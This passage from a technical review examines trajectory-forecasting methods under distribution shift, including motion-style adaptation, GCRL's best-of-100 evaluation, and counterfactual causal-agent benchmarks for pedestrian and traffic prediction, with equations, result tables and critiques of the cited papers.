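Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the forecaster on small amounts of data with a separation distance of 0.6 metres. Updating only the style modulator $f$ with two batches of 64 samples (128 in total) gave the same accuracy as updating the whole model with five (320 in total). With a single batch, updating the whole model gave noisy results and a higher average error than no adaptation. This is plausible because a large network can fit 64 examples in many ways, most of which don't carry over to new encounters.

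The paper describes the baseline that updates the whole model inconsistently, once as fine-tuning all parameters and once as fine-tuning $\psi$, $f$ and $g$, which would leave $\phi$ unchanged. Updating fewer parameters worked better in either case, but only the first description matches ordinary fine-tuning. Both the smaller update and the baseline start from the modular network, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ERM forecaster would adapt to the same samples.

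Test-time refinement reduced the error further. It changes the internal features $\tilde{z}$ for one prediction at a time and leaves the network's weights alone. The forecaster makes a prediction and feeds it back into the style encoder, which compares its style with that of observed reference scenes. The procedure then adjusts $\tilde{z}$ to make the styles more alike and predicts again. Liu and colleagues describe this only in words, but as a formula it would be roughly

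$$\tilde{z}^{(m+1)} = \tilde{z}^{(m)} - \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde{z}}\, L_{\text{style}}\big(g(\tilde{z}^{(m)}),\, o_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $o_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the reference scenes and $\eta$ is a step size. They used three iterations. In an illustration with two agents, a reference scene with the correct, large separation moved the predicted paths towards the true ones. A reference with a small separation moved them towards the wrong style. This is more direct evidence that the style encoder responds to separation distance than the error averages are, although it is one example. It also means that refinement can do harm if the reference scenes come from a crowd with different habits.

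Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, from the same laboratory, developed the idea of updating only a few parameters. They freeze the trained network and add a small correction to its encoder layers. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$W h + B A h$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with a shared inner dimension $r$, called the rank. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W$ has 65,536 weights. With $r = 2$, $A$ and $B$ together have 1,024, or 1.6% as many. Using a small rank assumes that styles differ in only a few respects. Unlike Liu and colleagues' approach, this one doesn't need several training environments with different styles.

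They tested it on a much larger change than a few centimetres of separation, by adapting a forecaster trained on real pedestrians to cyclists. The table gives the final displacement error, in pixels, for the best of 20 predictions. Before adaptation, the error on cyclists was 58 pixels.

| Method | 10 samples | 20 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 57.3 | 52.6 | 46.3 |
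| Fine-tune the encoder only | 51.9 | 46.8 | 43.1 |
| Low-rank correction | 50.0 | 45.6 | 41.7 |

Encoder-only fine-tuning, attributed to Liu and colleagues, updates more of the network than the style modulator does. With 10 samples, fine-tuning the whole network hardly helps, which is consistent with the simulated result for a single batch. Most of the improvement comes simply from restricting the update. The low-rank form improves the result by another one to two pixels, which is about the size of the spread between runs.

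### GCRL, which samples many futures

Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues call their method GCRL, for generative causal representation learning. Its causal model also divides the hidden causes of movement into invariant features $z$ and style features $s$. Both affect the observed past $x$ and the future $y$, and the past affects the future directly. The environment $e$ affects only the style. Because $z$ and $s$ influence both past and future, the model treats them as confounders, common causes that can distort the apparent effect of one on the other. To remove the distortion, it averages over them:

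$$p(y \mid do(x), e) = \int p(y \mid x, s, z)\, p(s \mid e)\, p(z)\, ds\, dz$$

The notation $do(x)$ means that someone sets the past from outside instead of merely observing it.

This quantity may not be the right one for a forecaster to estimate. Suppose that people in a square differ in how much room they like to keep, and one pedestrian has just given someone an unusually wide berth. In an ordinary conditional prediction, this is evidence that the same person will do so again. Under $do(x)$, it is no evidence of the person's style, because someone else imposed it. In the simulated data, every agent in an environment has the same separation distance, so the difference between the two predictions matters less once the environment is known.

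The working method does use the clue. Its encoder estimates $s$ and $z$ from the observed past, and the forecaster averages over those estimates, $q(s \mid x)$ and $q(z \mid x)$, instead of over $p(s \mid e)$ and $p(z)$. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues equate the two averages, arguing that training eventually makes the estimates match the general distributions. But if they matched exactly for every input, $s$ and $z$ would contain no information about the particular past. For the separation-distance experiments, the loss that GCRL minimises amounts, up to constants and scaling, to

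$$\min_{n \le N} \lVert y - \hat{y}_n \rVert^2 \; - \; E\big[\log p(x \mid s, z)\big] \; + \; KL\big(q(s \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(s)\big) \; + \; KL\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the error of the best of $N$ sampled futures, with $N = 20$ in training. The second rewards features from which the model can reconstruct the observed past. The two $KL$ terms measure how far the estimated features are from their general distributions, called priors. The style prior is a mixture of five bell-shaped clusters, so that different environments can occupy different clusters. All environments share the same prior for the invariant features. On the simulated data, $s$ and $z$ each have only two dimensions.

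GCRL has a harder task than Liu and colleagues' network in that it estimates the style from the same 8 past steps that an ERM forecaster receives, with no extra style observations. Its ADE was 8.8% lower than theirs on average over the eight distances from 0.1 to 0.8 metres. GCRL's error barely changed inside the training range, but Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues concluded that the forecaster needs fine-tuning outside it.

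### A hundred guesses against one

The 8.8% figure comes from an evaluation in which GCRL generates 100 futures for each case and is scored only on the one closest to the truth. Liu and colleagues say they predicted a single path per case in their noise experiments and kept most of those settings for the style-shift experiments. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues don't mention giving Liu and colleagues' method 100 attempts, and they present multiple samples as an advantage of GCRL's generative approach. The comparison is therefore probably between the best of 100 GCRL predictions and a single prediction from the other method.

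That is a large advantage, and *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) calls error estimates of this kind overly optimistic. In *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, Kothari and Alahi (2022) demonstrated the problem by testing a predictor that learns nothing. It takes a person's last velocity and combines five directions with four speeds to produce 20 fixed paths. On the ETH scene, the best of these 20 had an ADE of 0.6 metres, compared with 0.7 for the neural forecaster STGAT. When only three predictions counted, STGAT did better, with 0.9 metres compared with 1.1 for the fixed paths.

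Scoring only the best of 100 guesses could hide a style shift completely. In the head-on example, the sideways shift is between 0.35 and 0.68 metres for all eight separation distances. A forecaster could spread 50 guesses evenly over that range on each side, and one of them would be within 4 millimetres of the correct shift at every distance, even if the forecaster couldn't distinguish the styles. GCRL doesn't achieve this, since it still has trouble beyond 0.5 metres, but its low errors don't show that it has recognised the style.

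Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues plot GCRL's error for different numbers of samples and describe the effect as significant. A fair comparison would use one sample from each method, or give Liu and colleagues' network a way to produce 100. GCRL's 8.8% lead is weak evidence that it handles new distances better, because the two methods used such different numbers of samples. A comparison with one sample each could well reverse the lead.

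The same problem affects the adaptation result. After fine-tuning on one to six batches from a distance outside the training range, GCRL's ADE was 34.3% lower on average than that of Liu and colleagues' method, again with the best of 100. This gap is larger, so some of it may remain in a fair comparison. The paper is inconsistent about which parts the adaptation changed. One passage lists the style encoder, the style prior and both decoders, while another states that only the prior's weights changed. The longer list is more plausible, because the forecaster predicts from the style encoder's estimates, which changing the prior alone wouldn't affect.

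### What GCRL's two sets of features contain

Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues trained reduced versions of GCRL and tested them at 0.6 metres.

| Version | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0871 | 0.1047 |
| Without coupling layers | 0.0772 | 0.0916 |
| Invariant features only | 0.1054 | 0.1347 |
| Style features only | 0.2188 | 0.2418 |

Coupling layers are extra network layers that let the priors take more complicated shapes. Removing them lowered the error by 11%, which suggests that the full model is more complex than this dataset requires. The paper's table doesn't include the spread between seeds, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

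The version with only invariant features had a 21% higher error than the full model, though the paper calls the two "on par". Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues take this version's good performance as a sign that these features are invariant across environments. Results at one test distance can't establish that, and they would need to show that its error rises less than the full model's between the training distances and 0.6 metres. Adding the style features does reduce the error, but the version that relies on them alone does much worse.

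These numbers are not directly comparable with the 0.107 metres that Liu and colleagues' full method scored at the same distance, because they are again the best of 100 predictions and the 0.107 probably came from a single one. If they were comparable, GCRL without any style features would seem to match a network designed around style. GCRL's printed formula for ADE also divides the errors of 12 steps by 11, which would raise every value by 9% if the code did the same.

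In a separate analysis, Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues tested whether GCRL learns the same features each time it is trained. They trained it with five seeds and compared the features from different runs using a score called MCC, which pairs up features and averages their correlations. After they aligned one run's features with another's using a fitted linear transformation plus an offset, the score was 0.956 for the style features and 0.049 for the invariant ones. Without the alignment, the scores were −0.16 and −0.025.

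A score of 0.956 means that different runs learned nearly the same style features, apart from rotation, scaling and shifts, but those features may not represent separation distance. The model also has to reconstruct the agents' absolute positions, so the runs could instead agree on a feature for where on the circle an agent is walking. A researcher could easily check this by testing how well the two style features predict separation distance, which is known from the simulator's settings.

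*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that MCC approaches 1 when the underlying factors are strongly correlated, even if the learned features are still mixtures of them. The paper analyses comparisons with known true factors rather than between runs, but MCC relies on correlations in both cases. If GCRL's two style dimensions mostly follow the same quantity, the high score may overstate how well each is determined.

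The near-zero score for the invariant features is harder to reconcile with the method's purpose. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues attribute it to missing information. For example, a model would need images of the surroundings to learn that people avoid obstacles. Another possibility is that these features are mostly random noise. The last $KL$ term in the loss pushes them towards a prior that is the same for every input. If that term reached zero, the features would carry no information about the past, and two runs would produce unrelated features. The term did converge to zero during training on ETH-UCY, but the paper doesn't report it for the simulated crowds. A decoder that also receives the past directly, as $p(y \mid x, s, z)$ permits, could still use the noise to vary its guesses, which helps when only the best of 100 counts.

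Later forecasters also divide features into invariant and variable ones, but some discard the variable part. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reserves a fixed percentage of its map features as invariant and replaces the rest with random numbers during training, so that the decoder learns not to rely on them. This makes sense for details of a road map that don't affect how vehicles move. But doing the same to separation distance would remove the information needed to predict how wide a detour an agent will make.

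## Simulated tests with agents removed, added or rearranged

The separation-distance tests change how agents avoid one another. A simulator can also keep the avoidance rule fixed and change which agents are in the scene. If a researcher reruns a scene from the same start without one of its agents, any difference in the other agents' paths is due to that agent's absence. Researchers can't do this on a real street because they can't repeat the scene under the same conditions.

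*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Liu, Rahimi and colleagues, 2023) used such counterfactual scenes to test whether forecasters respond to the right neighbours. The same laboratory produced the separation-distance dataset. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues presented a revised version of the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

### How far one neighbour moves a path

The ego agent is the one whose path the forecaster has to predict. Let $y_\varnothing$ be its future path in the original scene and $y_R$ its future path after a rerun without a set of neighbours $R$. The causal effect of those neighbours is

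$$E_R = \lVert y_\varnothing - y_R \rVert$$

where the bars stand for the distance between the two paths, averaged over the predicted steps. The calculation is the same as for ADE, but it compares two simulated futures instead of a prediction and the truth.

For example, if the head-on pair from earlier, with discs of radius 0.3 metres and speeds of 1 m/s, instead start to react when they are 9.6 metres apart, each turns by 3.6 degrees and they pass 4.8 seconds (12 steps) later. A's distance from the straight path it would have taken without B grows evenly from 0.025 metres at the first step to 0.30 metres at the last. B's causal effect on A, the average over the 12 steps, is therefore 0.16 metres.

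To get a forecaster's estimate of the effect, the researcher runs it on both versions of the scene and measures the distance between its two predictions. The average causal error (ACE) compares these estimates with the simulated effects for all $K$ neighbours, removing one at a time:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big|\, \hat{E}_i - E_i \,\big|, \qquad \hat{E}_i = \lVert \hat{y}_\varnothing - \hat{y}_i \rVert$$

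Suppose a forecaster predicts that A will end up 0.12 metres to the side when B is present and walk straight when B is absent. Its estimate of B's effect on A is 0.065 metres, and its causal error is just under 0.10.

ACE compares only the sizes of two effects, so it has to be read alongside ADE. If the forecaster predicts a 0.30-metre drift to the left and ORCA turns A to the right, the causal error is zero, but the ADE is about 0.32 metres. A forecaster that always predicted the wrong passing side could therefore have an ACE of zero.

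The method also relies on the simulator being deterministic. ORCA has no random term, so rerunning an unchanged scene gives identical paths. Social Force has one, so two runs of the same scene would differ even with nobody removed, unless the program reused the same random numbers. Real pedestrians wouldn't repeat their paths exactly either, so a causal effect on them would be a difference between two ranges of possible paths rather than between two single paths.

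Even in a deterministic simulation, a measured effect can be misleading. If A and B are almost perfectly aligned, a distant third agent who shifts A by a centimetre may determine which side they pass on. Removing that agent then moves A's path by about 0.32 metres on average, twice the effect of B in the example. The difference between the runs is real, but it's a poor measure of how much attention A gives the third agent.

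### Direct, indirect and non-causal neighbours

Rahimi and colleagues sort neighbours by the size of their effect and by whether the ego agent can see them. A neighbour with an effect below 0.02 (presumably metres) is non-causal. One with an effect above 0.1 is a direct causal agent if it is visible to the ego agent in at least one time step, and an indirect causal agent if it never is. An indirect causal agent affects the ego agent through someone in between. For example, if the ego agent A is walking behind B and C crosses in front of B, then B slows down for C and A slows down for B, even if A never sees C.

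Standard ORCA limits an agent's sight only by the neighbour range. Rahimi and colleagues added a 210-degree field of view and let agents keep track of others they had seen recently. They also made some agents follow others, because people are usually unaffected by whoever is walking behind them. Many non-causal agents in the dataset are therefore probably behind the ego agent, and a forecaster could do well on them by ignoring everyone there.

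Because of the field of view, agents also don't always share the work of avoiding each other. If A can see B but B can't see A, A has to make the whole correction, as in the earlier case where B walked on. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted view may produce unnatural paths.

The main set has 20,000 scenes for training and 2,000 for testing, all in an open area. The scenes have 8 to 18 agents, including the ego agent, with an average of 13. The 2023 version of the work describes three more test sets of 2,000 scenes each, which no forecaster was trained on. The table gives the average number of neighbours per scene.

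| Set | Non-causal | Direct causal | Indirect causal | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, open area | 1.31 | 8.35 | 0.48 | 12.03 |
| Denser, open area | 9.47 | 12.27 | 2.55 | 28.98 |
| Narrow street | 8.23 | 12.22 | 3.09 | 29.01 |
| Plaza with people standing still | 7.49 | 14.64 | 2.78 | 28.93 |

The three categories don't add up to the total, presumably because neighbours with effects between 0.02 and 0.1 belong to none of them.

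In the denser set, the extra agents are near the ego agent or behind it. The street set is supposed to change the layout, with people walking from one end to the other, but it has as many agents as the denser set. Rahimi and colleagues doubled the number because they reasoned that people who walk in the same direction rarely interact, so a street needs more of them to be equally complex. But by their own labels, the street set has about 46% more direct causal neighbours than the main set and more than six times as many indirect ones. A higher error on the street set could come from the larger crowd as easily as from the layout. A street set with 12 neighbours per scene would help separate the two effects.

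### Small errors on neighbours who don't matter

Rahimi and colleagues trained five forecasters on the main set and measured their causal errors by type of neighbour. All values in the table are distances, presumably in metres.

| Forecaster | ADE | Causal error, non-causal | Causal error, direct | Causal error, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |
| Social LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
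| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| AutoBots | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |

Errors on non-causal neighbours are roughly ten times smaller than on causal ones (7 to 20 times for direct neighbours). Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasters are already partly robust to removing non-causal neighbours.

The ratio exaggerates how well the forecasters do, because an effect that is almost zero can't be underestimated by much. A forecaster that ignored everyone would estimate every effect as zero, so its error on non-causal neighbours would be below 0.02 metres by definition. All five forecasters do worse than that, so they react a little to people who have almost no influence. Still, their errors on these neighbours, 0.02 to 0.05 metres, are small next to their ordinary prediction errors of 0.26 to 0.33 metres, and the conclusion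 seems right when one neighbour is removed at a time.

AutoBots, a neural forecaster built on the transformer architecture, has the lowest ADE but the highest error on both kinds of causal neighbour. STGCNN has the lowest causal errors and the second-lowest ADE. Choosing a forecaster by its ADE would therefore select the one that least accurately predicts the effect of removing an influential neighbour.

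Rahimi and colleagues plotted the effects AutoBots estimated against the simulated ones and found that AutoBots underestimated them, most severely for indirect neighbours. The difference is smaller in the table, where the error is only 4% to 19% higher on indirect neighbours than on direct ones, depending on the forecaster. Rahimi and colleagues take the worse results on indirect neighbours as a sign that forecasters struggle to reason through a chain of agents. The forecasters also had few indirect neighbours to learn from, which may contribute. The main set has about one for every two scenes, compared with more than eight direct neighbours per scene.

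Some underestimation may come from averaging over different outcomes rather than from faulty reasoning. If B's presence makes A swerve left in half of all similar-looking scenes and right in the other half, the forecaster will predict a straight path, as it did for the two sites with opposite passing habits. The estimated effect is then close to zero, although the simulated effect is large every time. Forecasters that output several candidate paths can partly avoid this. Measuring the causal error only in scenes where a centimetre of noise leaves the outcome unchanged would show how much of the underestimation comes from this averaging.

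### Asking people which road users matter

Rahimi and colleagues built their dataset partly in response to *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark based on real traffic. Roelofs and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second driving scene, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. They told labellers to include doubtful cases, and counted a road user as causal if even one of the five marked it. On average, only 13% of road users in a scene were causal. A single labeller was responsible for 24% of the causal labels, which shows how much judgement the task involves.

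They then deleted road users from the recordings and reran six versions of three forecasters to predict the self-driving car's path. The error measure was minADE, the ADE of the best of six candidate paths. The table shows the average size of the change in minADE per scene, whether it rose or fell, and the share of scenes in which it fell for one forecaster, MultiPath++.

| Deleted from the scene | Average change in minADE (m) | Scenes that improved, MultiPath++ |
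|---|---|---|
| All causal road users | 0.145 | 42.7% |
| All non-causal road users | 0.131 | 43.0% |
| As many non-causal ones as there are causal ones | 0.051 | 49.6% |
| Everyone standing still, including parked cars | 0.089 | 51.0% |

In the benchmark's best-known result, deleting all non-causal road users changed minADE by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the forecaster. Improvements and deteriorations mostly cancelled out, so average minADE rose by only 2% to 8%. The 25% to 38% changes still show that predictions for individual scenes depend on road users who shouldn't matter. In one example, MultiPath++ predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road after the deletion.

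Rahimi and colleagues object that the labels leave out indirect effects. Roelofs and colleagues excluded these deliberately. If the self-driving car is behind a queue of five cars, they expected labellers to mark only the nearest one, although if the car at the front braked, it would eventually affect the self-driving car too. *Beyond Simulation* (2025), which uses causal road users to evaluate traffic simulators, also defines them by their direct effect.

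Removing an agent from a recording tests something different from removing one in a simulation. In a recording, the remaining cars keep their recorded paths. If someone deletes the first car in a queue, the car nearest the self-driving car still brakes, and so does the self-driving car, so the recorded path is still a reasonable target. But the forecaster has lost an early sign that the queue is about to slow down, and its prediction ought to change. In a simulation, the whole queue would drive on, and the correct path would change as well.

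The other objection is that the benchmark deletes all non-causal road users together, and their small effects may add up. Rahimi and colleagues found that in ORCA, removing two or more individually non-causal neighbours often changes the ego agent's path. If nine neighbours each had an effect of 0.015 metres and all pushed the same way, they could together move it by 0.135 metres, which is above the threshold for a causal agent. Some of the change in predictions may therefore be justified.

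The deletion results partly support this objection. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of causal and non-causal road users, deleting the causal ones changed minADE nearly three times as much, so the forecasters do distinguish between them. But much of the sensitivity to the full deletion comes from how many road users disappear. One explanation they offer is that nearly empty scenes are rare in training, which would make the deletion itself a distribution shift. They also suspect that forecasters use parked cars to work out where the road is, despite having a map. A parked car can help with this without influencing any other road user.

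### What people can judge and a rerun can't

Roelofs and colleagues chose human labels because removing one road user at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose two pedestrians are standing in front of a car. If only one is removed, the car still has to wait for the other, so each has a causal effect of zero. A person watching the scene would label both as causal. The simulated dataset has this weakness because its labels come from removing one neighbour at a time. Rahimi and colleagues describe this as a simplified setting and leave group effects to later work.

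If removing two pedestrians together moves a car's path by 3 metres but removing either alone does nothing, single removals miss their effect. A simulator could detect it by removing groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. For 12 neighbours, single removals take 12 reruns and all possible combinations take 4,095. The full set would let a researcher calculate each neighbour's Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing it over every order in which the neighbours could leave. In the example, each pedestrian gets 1.5 metres. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute a vehicle forecaster's predictions to surrounding road users, though these values measure influence on the forecaster, not on the real driver.

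Human labels also cover things that could have happened, because labellers were told to mark a road user if a driver would adjust to what that road user was likely to do. For example, a driver may slow down for a child at the kerb who never steps out. ORCA reacts only to predicted collisions, so a child standing outside the car's path would have no effect in a rerun.

The human labels have a different drawback, which is that nobody can check them. When five people disagree about a cyclist, no rerun can settle who is right. The simulated labels are exact, but only for agents that follow ORCA with a 210-degree field of view. If real pedestrians respond to footsteps behind them, the dataset will still count the people walking behind as non-causal and penalise a forecaster for taking them into account. The human labels are better evidence about which road users matter in traffic, while the simulated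 ones are better for measuring whether a forecaster gets the size of an effect right.

A later benchmark, *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), doesn't separate the effect of deleting road users from the difficulty of the scenes they were deleted from. The researchers reused the human labels and set aside the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal road users. They trained on the other scenes as recorded, then tested on the crowded ones with all non-causal road users deleted. The final displacement error of four forecasters, taking the best of six predictions, was 21% to 27% higher than on familiar scenes. But the error of a simple model that sees only the self-driving car's own past also rose by 12%. Deleting other road users can't affect that model, so the crowded scenes must be harder to predict for some other reason. Running the four forecasters on the same scenes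 before the deletion would show how much of their increase the deletion caused.

### Penalties that use the reruns

Rahimi and colleagues used the counterfactual scenes for training as well as for testing. Their penalties act on the forecaster's internal features. The encoder turns the original scene and the rerun without neighbour $i$ into features, and a small extra network converts these into vectors $p_\varnothing$ and $p_i$. The distance between them is one minus their cosine similarity:

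$$d_i = 1 - \frac{p_\varnothing \cdot p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing \rVert\, \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

Removing someone who matters should change the features more than removing someone who doesn't, so $d_i$ should be larger for neighbours with larger effects.

The contrastive penalty needs only a yes-or-no label for each neighbour. With $d^+$ for the distance after removing a causal neighbour, and $\tau$ for the same kind of constant as in the contrastive loss for motion styles, it is

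$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{\exp(d^+/\tau)}{\exp(d^+/\tau) + \sum_{k\ \text{non-causal}} \exp(d_k/\tau)}$$

The denominator of the paper's formula sums over causal neighbours, but the text describes non-causal ones, and only the text's version makes sense. The penalty falls as the causal neighbour's distance grows relative to the others. It does not depend on the size of the causal effect, so it pushes a neighbour with an effect of 0.2 metres as far away as one with an effect of 0.9 metres.

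The ranking penalty uses the sizes. It takes two neighbours with $E_i < E_j$ and charges for any pair whose distances are in the wrong order or too close together:

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = \max(0,\ d_i - d_j + m)$$

The margin $m$ is 0.001. For example, if neighbours with effects of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9 metres have distances of 0.002, 0.030 and 0.020, the first two are in the right order and that pair adds no penalty. The last two are in the wrong order, and their penalty is 0.030 − 0.020 + 0.001 = 0.011. Rahimi and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1,000 before adding it to the forecasting loss, so this pair adds 11. The penalty enforces only the order, so the forecaster still has to learn the size of each effect in metres from the forecasting loss.

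A ranking penalty could also make a style encoder order crowds by separation distance, which the contrastive loss for motion styles doesn't do. The separation distances set in the simulator give the correct order.

Rahimi and colleagues fine-tuned AutoBots with each penalty. They compared the results with ordinary AutoBots and with a remedy from Roelofs and colleagues, which randomly deletes non-causal road users during training. In its original setting, that remedy lowered the average change in MultiPath++'s minADE only slightly, from 0.150 to 0.138 metres.

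On the main test set, both penalties reduced AutoBots' causal error, and the ranking penalty reduced it most, for both small and large effects. On the shifted sets, the ranking penalty also gave ADEs that Rahimi and colleagues describe as "generally lower" than those of the other methods. They averaged these scores over five random seeds and present them only as charts. They note that the methods with lower causal errors also tended to predict better in the unfamiliar scenes, and infer that causal awareness and robustness are substantially correlated. The evidence for this correlation is suggestive at best, because it comes from four versions of one forecaster.

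The comparison also doesn't show why the ranking penalty helps. The penalty uses a rerun for each neighbour it compares, including reruns without causal neighbours, whereas the deletion remedy removes only non-causal ones. A fairer comparison would train ordinary AutoBots on the same reruns as extra forecasting examples, each with its own simulated future. If that model did equally well, the benefit would come from training on more varied crowds and not from the penalty. Rahimi and colleagues also applied the penalties when training on real recordings, where no such reruns exist.

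### A new crowd under the old rule

The density and street tests do not change the avoidance rule. A forecaster that had learned this version of ORCA exactly, and knew everyone's goal, would predict every path correctly in the main set, the denser set and the street. Errors in the density and street tests would show that a forecaster had learned something narrower, such as how groups of about 13 people tend to move in the open.

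Even a perfect copy of the training rule gives wrong answers when the separation distance changes. If the copy uses an added separation of 0.5 metres and the crowd now keeps 0.8 metres, it will be wrong even about two people meeting in an empty square. More practice at working out who affects whom won't correct this, because the same neighbour now has a different effect. Nothing in the ranking penalty's results suggests that it would help with a style shift like this.

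The causal effect could still be a useful measure for style shifts. In the head-on pair that starts to react at 9.6 metres, B's effect on A is 0.16 metres with no added separation, 0.30 metres with 0.5 added, and 0.38 metres with 0.8. A researcher could run a forecaster on each of these crowds with and without B and check whether its estimated effect grows similarly. If the estimate stayed near 0.30 metres at every setting, that would show that the forecaster was applying one fixed style, which an average displacement error alone can't show.

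## Distribution shifts made from real recordings

Researchers can also create a distribution shift from real recordings, either by adding an artificial input to them or by choosing which ones to leave out of training. The paths then come from real pedestrians and drivers, but the researchers usually know less about what differs between the training and test data than with a simulation.

### A noise reading that gives away the turn

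The noise experiment by Liu and colleagues offers the most control. They left the recorded paths in ETH-UCY as they were and gave the forecaster the artificial noise reading described earlier, as a third input besides each person's two coordinates. The reading $\sigma_t$ at time step $t$ is computed from the curvature $\gamma_t$:

$$\gamma_t = (\dot{x}_{t+8} - \dot{x}_t)^2 + (\dot{y}_{t+8} - \dot{y}_t)^2, \qquad \sigma_t = \alpha\,(\gamma_t + 1)$$

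Here $\dot{x}_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$ is how far the person moves along one axis in one time step, and $\dot{y}_t$ is the same for the other axis. The quantity $\gamma_t$ measures how much the velocity changes over eight steps, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the cue. For someone who covers half a metre per step and keeps walking straight, $\gamma$ is 0 and the reading equals $\alpha$. If the same person has turned 90 degrees eight steps later, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the reading is $1.5\alpha$.

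The forecaster observes steps 1 to 8. The printed formula makes the readings at those steps depend on velocities at steps 9 to 16, which are part of the future it has to predict. The readings therefore reveal how sharply someone is about to turn, though not in which direction. Real tracking noise presumably reveals much less.

Liu and colleagues apparently gave each of the four training scenes its own value of $\alpha$, from 1 to 8, and raised it to as much as 64 in the tests on the ETH scene. People walk the same paths at every value of $\alpha$, so the correct prediction stays the same and any rise in error must come from the change in the reading. The separation-distance tests can't isolate the cause of an error in this way, because larger distances also change the paths.

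Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues included GCRL in their rerun. The table gives the ADE in metres. Chen and colleagues' counterfactual method estimates the bias in a dataset and subtracts it.

| Method | α = 8 | α = 16 | α = 32 | α = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Counterfactual analysis | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.68 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
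| Invariance penalty, λ = 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Invariance penalty, λ = 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| GCRL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With ordinary training, most of the loss of accuracy occurs at the first value outside the training range. In an example that Liu and colleagues plot, the predicted paths get shorter as $\alpha$ grows, as if the person had abruptly slowed down. They conclude that a heavier penalty makes the forecaster more robust. In the rerun this holds at 32 but not at 64, where the heaviest penalty does worse than the middle one. The table gives no spread between runs, so that reversal could be due to chance.

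GCRL's error doesn't change at all. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues explain that their method learns to reconstruct its inputs and so removes the noise. But the experiment adds no noise to the coordinates, so it is more likely that GCRL ignores the third input. If so, a forecaster trained on the coordinates alone would be just as robust, which would be easy to check. GCRL's error at $\alpha = 8$ is 0.17 metres higher than that of ordinary training. This difference is a rough estimate of how much the cue helps while it is still reliable, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

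The size of the readings complicates the result. At $\alpha = 64$, every reading is at least 64. In training, someone who walked half a metre per step and then reversed direction would produce a reading of at most 16. A network can fail on an input four times as large as any it has seen, even if that input never correlated with anything. A researcher could separate the two problems by keeping $\alpha$ at 8 and swapping the readings between people, which would break the link with turning while keeping the values familiar.

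### Why the penalty works on noise but not on style

The invariance penalty had almost no effect when the separation distance changed, because the forecaster had nothing to use in place of that distance. Here it halves the error at $\alpha = 64$. To recover the curvature from the reading, a decoder has to compute $\gamma = \sigma/\alpha - 1$, so the right multiplier for $\sigma$ is 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, depending on the environment. No single multiplier suits all four, so using the reading incurs a penalty. The encoder can avoid this penalty by dropping the reading and relying on the observed coordinates, whose relation to the future is much more stable across the four scenes.

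The noise cue is also unusually easy to drop, because it has its own input and the network only needs to set that input's weights to zero. A cue such as crowd density is spread over everyone's coordinates, which the forecaster needs for other purposes. If the penalty removes the planted noise cue, that is therefore weak evidence that it would remove a cue like crowd density.

Liu and colleagues also ran the comparison on the original recordings, without the planted reading, holding out the Hotel scene and scoring one prediction per person. The ADE was 0.536 metres with ordinary training, 0.512 with counterfactual analysis and 0.457 with the penalty. The penalty's 15% improvement is too large to be explained by variation across the five seeds. But straight-line extrapolation does well on Hotel, with an ADE of 0.39 in the earlier comparison of old methods, so the penalty may have helped mainly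 by making the predicted paths straighter. Nobody knows which spurious feature, if any, it removed.

### Sorting recordings by what people did

A researcher can also leave the inputs unchanged and sort the recordings by a measured property. Liu and colleagues did this with the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows a university campus from above. They divided its trajectories into four domains by type of agent and average speed, trained a forecaster on three and adapted it to the fourth with a few samples. As with the simulated crowds, updating a small part of the network needed fewer samples than fine-tuning all of it.

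A simulator can set the speed each person prefers, but a recording only gives the average speed they reached, which also depends on the people around them. If two people both like to walk at 1.4 m/s but one gets stuck behind a group and averages 0.9 m/s, sorting by average speed puts them in different domains even though their habits are the same. The slow domain will also contain more crowded scenes, and a forecaster may fail on it because of the crowding.

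De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, removed manoeuvres from Argoverse, a dataset of recorded traffic. In separate experiments, they took left turns, right turns or high speeds out of the training data and then tested on recordings that included them. To measure turning, they add up the cross products of successive displacements:

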